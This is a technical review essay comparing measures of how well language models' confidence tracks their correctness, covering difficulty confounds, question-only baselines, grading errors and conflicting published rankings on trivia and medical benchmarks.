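Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested three related measures. In each of two experiments, 70 people decided whether two photographs showed the same face and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One measure, meta-U, is the information that confidence shares with the combination of stimulus and answer. The other two compare the distributions of confidence ratings for right and wrong answers. All three measures correlated with each other and with the M-ratio, at 0.53 or more in the first experiment and 0.68 or more in the second.

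This is only indirect support for using normalised metacognitive information on language models. Fitousi did not divide by the entropy of correctness, and both tasks had two choices. Fitousi treats meta-U as equal to Dayan's measure in such tasks, but meta-U also counts a habit of rating "same" answers higher than "different" ones, which may carry no information about correctness. The M-ratio was also an unreliable standard for comparison. It averaged 2.83 in the second experiment, with a standard deviation of 3.25, and Fitousi suspects that there were too few trials.

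Fitousi and Cacioli also disagree about tasks with more than two alternatives. Fitousi says Dayan's measure doesn't suit these tasks and proposes a version that uses the stimulus and the answer as well as the confidence. That version needs a fixed list of possible answers, which open-ended questions lack. Dayan's measure works with any number of alternatives if the aim is only to predict whether an answer is right.

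None of these measures was among the 17 that Rahnev tested for dependence on performance and bias. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen announce a comparison on the same tests.

### What the measure adds to AUROC

In practice, the two measures have mostly agreed. They ranked Cacioli's models identically on both sets of questions. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with either measure when they trained models to state their confidence. On school arithmetic, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Training hardly changed overall accuracy, so better answers are unlikely to explain gains of that size.

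The two measures can still differ, because information weights near-certainty more heavily. A fourth invented model, S, gets 160 of 200 answers right. It gives its lower rating to 25 answers, all of them wrong, and its higher rating to the other 175, 15 of which are wrong. S has the same accuracy and AUROC as Q.

| Model | AUROC | Normalised information | Errors found by checking 12.5% of answers | Errors found by checking 25% |
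|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.81 | 0.30 | 38% | 75% |
| S | 0.81 | 0.49 | 63% | 68% |

S scores much higher on information because every answer it rates low is wrong. S is the better model for a reviewer who can check an eighth of the answers, but a reviewer with time to check a quarter of them would find more of the errors with Q, despite its lower score.

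## Mixed question difficulty

Question difficulty affects measures of metacognitive sensitivity in two ways. Even an ideal observer's AUROC falls when all the questions get harder. And if a test mixes easy and hard questions, a model can score well just by being more confident on the easy ones.

### Certainties mixed with coin flips

Suppose a model answers 200 two-choice questions. It always gets the 100 easy ones right and can only guess at the 100 hard ones. Its confidence depends only on whether a question is easy or hard.

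| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | 100 | 0 |
| Hard | Low | 50 | 50 |

There are 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In 5,000 of them, the right answer came from an easy question and has the higher confidence. In the other 2,500, both answers came from hard questions, so their confidence is equal and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (5,000 + 1,250) ÷ 7,500 = 0.83.

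The AUROC is 0.5 on the hard questions alone. It is undefined on the easy ones because the model makes no errors, but it would also be 0.5 there if the model got a few wrong with the same high confidence.

The model's overall accuracy is 75%. An ideal observer with the same accuracy on questions of equal difficulty has an AUROC of only about 0.71 on a fine confidence scale, even though it uses all its evidence. Matching models on accuracy therefore doesn't solve the problem of mixed difficulty.

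The M-ratio doesn't correct for mixed difficulty either. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 easy questions and 55 of 100 hard ones right, so its accuracy is still 75%. If it has no response bias, its d' is 1.35. It gives high confidence to 63% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, and an ideal observer would need a d' of about 2.45 to do the same. The M-ratio is therefore about 1.8, even though the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones among either the easy questions or the hard ones.

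The invented model Q might be another such case. If its 75 answers at 0.99 were all to easy questions and its 25 answers at 0.90 were all to hard ones, its AUROC would be 0.81 overall but 0.5 within each group. Researchers can't detect this with any metric computed from confidence and correctness alone. They also need information about the questions or repeated answers to them.

### One contrast level and many

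Rahnev and Fleming measured the effect of mixed difficulty in people. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (2019), they reanalysed an experiment in which 31 participants saw two displays in a row, chose the one containing a striped patch of higher contrast, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The software kept adjusting the contrast to keep everyone's accuracy at about 71%, so each person's 500 trials varied in difficulty.

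Rahnev and Fleming scored each person on the most frequent contrast level only (about 122 trials), on that level and its two neighbours (about 320), and on all 500 trials. Average d' did not differ significantly between the three sets. All five measures of metacognition rose as the range of contrasts widened.

| Measure | Rise from one contrast level to all levels |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.034 |
| Phi | 0.047 |
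| Meta-d' | 0.238 |
| M-ratio | 0.178 |
| Meta-d' − d' | 0.253 |

The larger number of trials didn't cause the rise, since random samples of equal size gave similar results. People whose contrast varied more also showed a larger rise, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.50, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that they scored lower on the single level. The rise is the score on all levels minus the score on one level, so their lower single-level scores alone would tend to produce such a correlation.

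A change of 0.178 in M-ratio is large, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 (0.86) and DeepSeek (0.69) on sentiment in Servajean and Servajean's experiment. The sentences in that experiment presumably varied in difficulty too, so those M-ratios may be somewhat too high.

The M-ratio fails here because it divides by a d' computed over all the trials, which corrects for average performance but not for the variation around it. Rahnev and Fleming add a second mechanism, in which varying the contrast spreads out the evidence. If confidence has noise of its own, this lowers d' more than it lowers meta-d', so the ratio goes up. They don't think this mechanism is the main cause, because it would have lowered AUROC, phi and meta-d', all of which rose.

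The paper argues that a score on mixed trials can describe the test and hide differences between people. In an extreme mixture of invisible and obvious patches, everyone would give low confidence to the invisible ones and high confidence to the obvious ones, and so would seem to have the same excellent metacognition. This is the paper's answer to the possible objection that the score on mixed trials is the true one and the score on a single level is too low.

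### Why benchmarks are exposed

An experimenter can hold contrast constant, but benchmark makers usually want a wide range of difficulty to separate weak models from strong ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many responses per question from five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In 425 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question, the responses were either all right or all wrong. For those combinations, the model's accuracy on the question is enough to predict whether a particular response is right.

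Confidence tends to follow difficulty. Cacioli asked seven small models 524 trivia questions, and a question's difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the models' average confidence on it, even though nearly all the confidence ratings were close to the top of the scale.

When a benchmark has one answer per question, AUROC can compare only answers to different questions. Sampling more answers per question hardly changes this if researchers pool them all. Zhou and colleagues measured token-probability confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the response. In pairs of one right and one wrong response, the right one had the higher confidence 80.1% of the time when the responses were to different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they were to the same question. About 99% of all the pairs were from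 different questions, so the pooled AUROC, 0.799, was close to the different-question figure.

The problem remains even when every model answers the same questions, because the spread of difficulty depends on the model. A benchmark that is half trivial and half impossible for one model may be uniformly easy for a stronger one.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A common way to improve a language model's accuracy is to sample many responses to a question and take the most frequent answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each response's vote by the model's confidence in it, hoping to reach the same accuracy with fewer samples. They therefore needed confidence scores that could help them choose among several answers to the same question.

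They illustrate why ordinary metrics are a poor guide to this with an example model. It gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it states those probabilities as its confidence. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, its Brier score is 0.0475 and its AUROC is 0.95. But its confidence is useless for weighting votes, because every answer to a given question gets the same confidence.

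Their alternative, within-question discrimination, uses only pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question:

within-question discrimination = pairs in which the right response has higher confidence ÷ all such pairs

If ties get half credit, this metric is AUROC restricted to pairs from the same question. The published formula gives ties no credit, but one tested method outputs only 0 or 1 and still scored 52.2%, which suggests that the calculation handled ties differently. Questions of medium difficulty count most because they contribute the most pairs. With 30 responses per question, a question with 15 correct responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct responses contributes 29.

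Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, with 30 samples per question. They compared four kinds of confidence. Response probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "1" when asked to rate its response as 0 or 1. The saving in the table is how many fewer samples a weighted vote of ten responses uses than an unweighted vote of the same accuracy.

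| Confidence | Saving | Within-question discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The stated rating of 0 or 1 had by far the best ECE after rescaling but was the least useful for weighting votes. P(True) asks for the same two ratings but keeps the probability the model assigned to the one it chose. It saved the most samples, with an unweighted vote needing 18.6 on average to match a weighted vote of ten.

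The four methods rank in the same order by within-question discrimination as by savings. With only four methods, though, an unrelated metric would match that order by chance one time in 24. The comparison also leaves out ordinary pooled AUROC, so it shows that good calibration doesn't predict usefulness for voting, but not whether pooled AUROC does.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee that a confidence-weighted vote will pick the right answer either. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four responses share the same wrong answer and have a weight of 1 each, while one right response has a weight of 2. The confidence ranks the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

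Their own results also show that much of the advantage on whole benchmarks came from questions with all responses right or all wrong. They took pairs of questions and checked whether the question the model answered right more often also had the higher average confidence. It did in 74.0% of pairs. When they dropped the all-right and all-wrong questions, the figure fell to 66.6%, and the difference from average within-question AUROC (0.615) was no longer statistically clear.

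### Predictors that see only the question

Another way to measure the effect of difficulty is to train a predictor to forecast a model's errors from the questions alone. If it predicts them as well as the model's own confidence does, that confidence is weak evidence of self-monitoring.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. The classifier used the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many of the answers. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. It could use differences in Llama's accuracy between topics, or the greater chance of guessing correctly when a question has only two options.

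On the dataset ParaRel, Seo and colleagues then tested the predictors on topics that were absent from their training data.

| Test topics | Question-only classifier (AUROC) | Probe of Llama's hidden states (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| New | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.89 is only 0.06 higher than the 0.83 of a predictor with no access to Llama. On new topics the probe does much worse, but its lead grows to 0.13, so it does seem to pick up something about Llama itself. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as the contribution of self-awareness. This is only an approximation, because AUROCs don't add up in this way.

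Token-probability confidence from a prompt that asked for one-word answers had an AUROC of 0.69 on the familiar topics, well below the question-only classifier. On the new topics, its AUROC was 0.73, well above the classifier's. This signal needs very little training, so it has less opportunity to learn which topics are hard.

Ghosh and colleagues tested an even simpler baseline, a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question. The task was to predict whether a model's sampled answers would agree, not whether they were correct. On factual questions, a probe at the earliest informative layer failed to beat the baseline in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset. The probe beat the baseline in all 11 at its best layer, but picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe.

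Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agents in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Before an agent started a task, they predicted whether it would succeed from how often the same model had succeeded on similar tasks. The table compares these predictions with the confidence the agent stated after finishing, averaged over four models that include Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

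| Tasks | Past success on similar tasks (AUROC) | Stated confidence afterwards (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.67 | 0.77 |

On AppWorld, knowing the task was more informative than the agent's stated confidence in its finished work. On software repairs, the agent's confidence was clearly more informative, so it must reflect more than how similar tasks had gone. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the task-based lookup used hundreds or thousands of graded attempts and the stated confidence used none.

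### Another model's confidence

A question-only classifier may miss aspects of difficulty that take knowledge to recognise, so another language model of similar ability is a tougher baseline. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

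These two figures only weakly support that conclusion. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have been about as accurate. AUROC would have been a better choice here because a constant prediction scores 0.5.

When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise a wrong answer. A comparison that shows the answer to another model therefore partly measures how much that model knows.

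*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) avoided both difficulties by using AUROC and probing hidden states before the models generated an answer. The study trained probes to predict whether a model would be right, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that read the same question. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage over another model's.

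But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, probes of the model's own states now did better than probes of another model's states in all nine comparisons. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC in a repeat that added a larger model as another possible source. There was no advantage on mathematics.

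The selection puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The two models have opposite results on every remaining question, so any sign of the other model's own success is now misleading. The gap is evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but it probably overstates how much this information helps on ordinary questions.

### Choosing a control

The most direct control is to divide the questions into bands of similar difficulty, compute AUROC within each band and average the results, as Rahnev and Fleming recommend for contrast levels. Researchers should measure difficulty without using the tested model's answers, for example by how often other models get each question right. Sorting questions by whether the tested model answered correctly would leave no band with both right and wrong answers, which AUROC requires.

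Subject labels are a poor substitute for difficulty. In the atlas of 33 models, Cacioli computed AUROC for individual MMLU subjects and found that subjects in the same domain were no more alike across models than subjects in different domains. Dividing a test also makes the estimates less precise. In the atlas, the uncertainty intervals for a single model and domain had a median width of 0.20. Wider difficulty bands contain more errors, but difficulty also varies more within each band.

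Comparing answers to the same question completely removes the spread in difficulty, but it requires repeated sampling and discards every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The discarded questions can contain evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model is always right about who wrote one obscure novel and always wrong about who wrote another, and its confidence is high for the first and low for the second. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but neither question yields both a right and a wrong answer to compare. Within-question discrimination is the right measure for choosing among answers to a question, but it is too strict as a general test of whether a model's confidence reflects what it can answer correctly.

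Some of that knowledge still matters in matched subsets like those of Ashuach and colleagues, since a question that one model can answer and a similar model can't is neither easy for both models nor hard for both. But these questions are unusual, and the result depends on which other model is chosen.

A question-only baseline is the easiest control to add to an existing benchmark, because it needs only the questions and the grades. Subtracting its AUROC from the model's is a crude comparison. A better method is to train one predictor on the question alone and another on the question plus the model's confidence, then test whether the second does better on new questions. A question-only baseline is still trained on the tested model's results, so its predictions reflect which topics the model is weak in, even though it doesn't use the model's confidence.

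### Is recognising hard questions enough?

One could reply that recognising hard questions is itself useful self-knowledge. A reviewer who checks the least confident answers catches more errors if confidence follows difficulty, regardless of how the model arrives at that confidence.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's confidence over the first 1,000 tokens of a response was a good guide to how hard the question was, although it hardly distinguished right from wrong responses to the same question. They used this confidence to decide how many responses to sample, stopping early when it was high. Compared with always sampling 256 responses and taking the majority answer, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% and lowered accuracy only from 78.71% to 78.44%.

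The reply is right for a user whose questions resemble the benchmark. It is weaker as a defence of the score, because the same ability is less useful when the mix of questions changes. If a user asks the model in the first example only hard questions, every answer gets low confidence and half of them are wrong. The confidence can't show this user which half to check, and the user couldn't tell that from the benchmark AUROC of 0.83.

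The reply also doesn't support a claim that the model monitors itself. A person reading the questions can often tell which are hard without the model, and so can a small classifier. If that classifier predicts the model's errors as well as the model's confidence does, a company could use it instead, and the model's AUROC is no evidence of self-monitoring. Evidence of self-knowledge has to come from what the model's confidence or hidden states add to such a baseline. The agents' confidence seems to improve on it for software repairs, and hidden states improve on it slightly for factual questions.

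## Published conclusions that changed with the metric

Three versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) ranked the same four models by metacognitive efficiency. Mistral-7B came last in version 1, first in version 2 and third in version 3. Other published conclusions have also depended on the metric, but often they depended as much on the grading, the questions and chance.

### Three rankings of four models

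Besides Mistral-7B-Instruct, Cacioli tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers across the four models. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A program marked an answer correct if it matched an accepted answer exactly or very closely. The results below are for a temperature of 1.0.

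In version 1, from March, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. Mistral had the highest AUROC (0.861) and the lowest M-ratio (0.852).

Version 2, from mid-July, dropped the M-ratio because open-ended questions don't provide the separate d' it needs. Cacioli reanalysed the same answers and grades using normalised metacognitive information.

| Model (version 2) | Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | AUROC | Normalised information | Normalised information, Natural Questions |
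|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7 | 0.855 | 0.328 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8 | 0.839 | 0.292 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3 | 0.831 | 0.276 | 0.192 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0 | 0.747 | 0.143 | 0.108 |

Mistral now ranked first. On TriviaQA, the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about its errors, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli was cautious about this result and suggested an explanation unrelated to self-monitoring. A weak model makes many blatant errors, which tend to get low confidence, while a stronger model's remaining errors are near-misses that are harder to detect.

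Version 3, from the end of July, used the same metric but corrected the grading of the models' answers. The old grader had failed to recognise 53% of one model's correct answers. With the new grades, Mistral's normalised information on TriviaQA fell to 0.206. The correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. Mistral now scored lowest on Natural Questions, at 0.085 compared with 0.108 for Gemma-2.

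| Version | Grades | Metric | Mistral's score | Mistral's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | AUROC | 0.861 | First |
| 1 | Original | M-ratio | 0.852 | Last |
| 2 | Original | AUROC | 0.855 | First |
| 2 | Original | Normalised information | 0.328 | First |
| 3 | Corrected | Normalised information | 0.206 | Third |

Mistral moved from last to first when the metric changed, then to third when the grades changed. The change of metric mostly removed an error in the analysis. Anyone who had relied on AUROC in March would already have made version 2's mistake of ranking Mistral first.

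The evidence for a link with accuracy was always weak because it came from only four models. With that few, chance alone produces a perfectly inverse order one time in 24 and a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy by withholding their doubtful answers, both in version 2 and after regrading. This isn't surprising, since the informativeness of confidence and the accuracy gain both depend on how well confidence ranks the same answers. In version 2, withholding the less confident half of the answers raised Mistral's accuracy by 28.0 points, to 70.7%, and Gemma-2's by 17.4 points, to 77.4%. Gemma-2 reached the higher accuracy despite its smaller gain, so the gain alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. After regrading, Mistral no longer gained the most.

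### How grading errors change sensitivity

Grading errors can raise or lower a sensitivity score. Suppose a grader marks ten of the invented model Q's 80 correct answers as wrong.

| Right answers marked wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised information | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Ten with 0.90 confidence | 70% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Ten with 0.99 confidence | 70% | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

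Expected calibration error (ECE) rises by the same amount whether the answers wrongly marked incorrect had low or high confidence, because Q is overconfident at both levels. The sensitivity measures rise in one case and fall in the other.

In the first case, the same mistake makes Q look less accurate and more sensitive. If a grader makes this mistake for some models but not others, it can create an inverse relationship between measured accuracy and sensitivity. This may have happened in version 2. Mistral's score fell sharply after regrading, which suggests that Mistral had tended to give low confidence to the correct answers that were marked wrong.

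The usual statistical checks did not reveal the problem. In version 2, accuracy rose steadily from the least confident quarter of answers to the most confident quarter for every model on both question sets. Mistral's normalised information had a 95% confidence interval of 0.307 to 0.353, far above the corrected value of 0.206. Such an interval accounts for random variation in which questions were sampled, but not for wrong grades. The agreement between AUROC and normalised information did not reveal the problem either, because both were calculated from the same grades.

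Answer length is a likely source of such errors because it can affect both the grade and the confidence. Cacioli's grader missed correct names inside longer sentences, and the token probabilities of a full sentence depend on its wording as well as on the name.

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and gets 80% of each right. Its confidence is high for every short answer and low for every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly fails half of the correct long answers, the results look like this:

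| Answers | Confidence | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | 40 | 10 |
| Long | Low | 20 | 30 |

The AUROC is now 0.71, although the confidence contains no information about correctness. A confidence source that didn't depend on length would get no such boost, so a comparison of several sources could rank them by how closely they follow length. A grader that favoured long answers would instead push this model's AUROC below 0.5.

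Researchers can check for this by grading a sample by hand and comparing the grader's error rates on short and long answers. They should do so separately for each model, because a fault that affects all models equally is less likely to change their ranking.

### A quantisation study that relies on the M-ratio

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, April 2026) still bases its main claim on the M-ratio. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli ran a 16-bit version and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at about five bits, on the same 3,000 trivia questions and compared four subject areas.

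| Subject | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts goes from the worst-monitored subject to the best by M-ratio when the quantisation format changes, but the order of the subjects by AUROC stays the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the M-ratio rankings in the two formats, though the ranks in the table give −0.20. The paper concludes that quantisation changes d' by different amounts in different subjects, and that dividing by d' makes the subjects appear to change order. It recommends AUROC when the format may change.

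That recommendation is sensible, but the paper still treats the M-ratio as a valid measure of efficiency in trivia, a view that the July revision of the other study rejects. The d' values don't follow accuracy. In the 16-bit format, the model was most accurate in geography (71.1%), but its d' was highest in history, where its accuracy was 66.8%. All the d' values were below 0.9, low enough to make an M-ratio unstable. Servajean and Servajean prefer meta-d' to AUROC when task performance varies, but they used tasks with two real alternatives.

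Quantisation may not have caused the reordering. In an earlier analysis of the same model, also in the 5-bit format but on different trivia questions, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, at 0.79. In the table, science has the highest 5-bit M-ratio, at 1.35. The order therefore changed between question sets even though the format stayed the same, and chance error in the M-ratio could explain both this change and the one between formats.

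Cacioli chose science for extra training because of the earlier M-ratio. The training used 651 examples intended to raise confidence on correct science answers. It doubled the gap between the average log-probability of right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but the estimate of meta-d' in science fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The meta-d' estimates are imprecise. When Cacioli compared the science training with an equal amount of training on all four subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in meta-d' ran from −0.46 to 0.42, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

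AUROC would have pointed to science in both formats, so it was the safer metric here. But its order of subjects stayed the same partly by luck, because in the 16-bit format the top three subjects are only 0.012 apart and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02.

### Two verdicts on medical models

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues concluded that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. In August 2026, Nazzal reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*.

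The two papers tested different abilities. According to Nazzal, Griot and colleagues used the MetaMedQA set of medical questions and found that models failed to recognise missing answers, unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge. Nazzal measured how well verbalised confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones in 45 invented cases, each presented with three versions of the prompt. The model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Excluding the deliberately undecidable cases, GPT-4.1 nano answered 93.5% of 108 trials correctly, and its AUROC was 0.876.

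*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) helps separate the effects of the questions, the model and the metric. It applied the same kind of confidence analysis to 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Missing answers recognised (%) | Unanswerable questions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazzal's cases | GPT-4.1 nano | 93.5 | 0.876 | Not tested | Not tested |
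| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4 | 0.582 | 19.1 | 25.9 |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 0.819 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

Switching to MetaMedQA lowers AUROC by 0.29 for the same model, and switching to GPT-5.5 raises it by 0.24 on the same questions. Accuracy also changed by a large amount in both comparisons. Because even an ideal observer's AUROC falls when its evidence gets weaker, neither comparison shows that self-monitoring itself got worse or better.

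The choice of metric can't explain the whole disagreement, because GPT-4.1 nano does badly on MetaMedQA by every measure in the table. The choice matters more for GPT-5.5, whose AUROC of 0.819 looks good even though the model failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. A hospital that expected the model to say when a question had no answer would get little reassurance from that AUROC.

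The recognition rates are hit rates, so a model that called every question unanswerable would score 100%. Without the matching false-alarm rates, we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's improvement comes from better detection and how much from a greater willingness to call questions unanswerable.

Calibration also depends on the questions. GPT-4.1 nano's average confidence was almost the same on Nazzal's cases (78.4%) and MetaMedQA (79.7%), but it was underconfident on the first set (ECE 0.151) and overconfident on the second (ECE 0.276).

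The favourable verdict itself depends on only seven errors in the main analysis. All seven were in moderately clear Alzheimer-type cases, five with conflicting information and two with missing information. The other ten combinations of evidence strength and information quality had no errors. If we replace each confidence rating with the average for its combination, the AUROC is still about 0.86. Most of the score could therefore come from lower confidence in the harder kinds of case, although the calculation somewhat overstates this contribution because the averages include the ratings of the wrong answers.

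After Nazzal adjusted for the strength and quality of the evidence, confidence was still about five points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This suggests that confidence reflected more than the difficulty of the case. But the adjusted figure comes from the same seven errors, which involved at most five different cases.

The M-ratio would have supported the opposite conclusion. On the same 108 trials, Nazzal also estimated a d' of 3.46 and a meta-d' of 1.07, which give an M-ratio of 0.31. This would mean that the confidence ratings lacked most of the available information. However, an ideal observer with a d' of 1.07 and no response bias would have an AUROC of only about 0.67, so the low meta-d' is hard to reconcile with the observed AUROC of 0.876.

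The fit is probably unreliable. All seven errors were Alzheimer-type cases that the model attributed to depression, so the fit had no ratings from wrong "Alzheimer-type" answers. Nazzal treats the M-ratio as exploratory for similar reasons.

Nazzal's comparison of models is fragile too. Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models don't necessarily discriminate better, citing AUROCs of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. But GPT-4.1 mini's value is based on only four errors. GPT-5.5 made none, so it has no AUROC on these cases and they can't be used to rank its sensitivity, although it did well on MetaMedQA.

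### Verbalised confidence against token probabilities

Researchers have long disagreed over whether to ask a model for its confidence or compute it from token probabilities. The main early objection to asking was that models were overconfident. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that models usually state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five. It cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to be overconfident when rating their answers to 150 radiology questions from 1 to 10.

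Confidence ratings can all be too high and still rank answers well, but the medical study also found that smaller models' confidence stayed high whether or not the answer was right.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of confidence using 347,496 responses from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The table shows four of the ten methods in the main comparison, with scores averaged over models and question sets.

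| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AUCPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 | 0.696 |
| Classifier using token-probability statistics | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 | 0.655 |
| Classifier reading the response | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| The same, with the reasoning steps marked | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 | 0.678 |

Token probabilities score much better than verbalised confidence on ECE and slightly better on AUROC. But verbalised confidence scores best of all ten methods on AUCPR, the area under a curve of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) against recall (the share of all right answers that the system accepts). Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that verbalised confidence is good at identifying some of the right answers.

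The treatment of ties could also produce this result. By convention, the curve starts at a precision of 1 when no answers are accepted. If software joins the points with straight lines, the invented model P scores 0.90, even though its confidence is constant and a random ranking of its answers should score 0.80. Models often repeat a few values when they verbalise confidence, so this method would favour verbalised confidence over more finely graded scores.

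The ECE comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the token-probability classifier on graded answers but did not adjust verbalised confidence. Training can correct overconfidence without improving how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated all their signals, verbalised confidence did well on ECE and worst on resolution. AUROC is therefore a fairer comparison here, although the classifier could also learn from its training which kinds of question were hard. The classifier's AUROC lead of 0.036 is smaller than the standard deviation between models, which was 0.06 for verbalised confidence.

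Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between calibration and discrimination, but across the ten methods in their main results table, better ECE generally went with better AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Their reason is that no method had both the best ECE and the best AUROC, but the method with the best ECE had an AUROC only 0.002 below the best.

They did observe a trade-off during development, when tuning for AUROC alone often produced badly calibrated classifiers. They therefore chose each trained method's settings for the final comparison by a weighted sum of AUROC and calibration, which may be one reason the two metrics mostly agree in the results. The conflict can be sharper when the task is to choose among several answers to one question. Of Taubenfeld and colleagues' four confidence sources, the best calibrated was the least useful for this task.

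### Passing on AUROC and failing on ECE

Newer models can still look good or bad depending on the metric. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after solving 100 problems. To pass, a rating needed an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15. They also trained a small classifier for each model to combine the two ratings into one score.

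| Model | AUROC, rating after solving | ECE, rating after solving | AUROC, combined score | ECE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 | 0.757 | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.834 | 0.149 |
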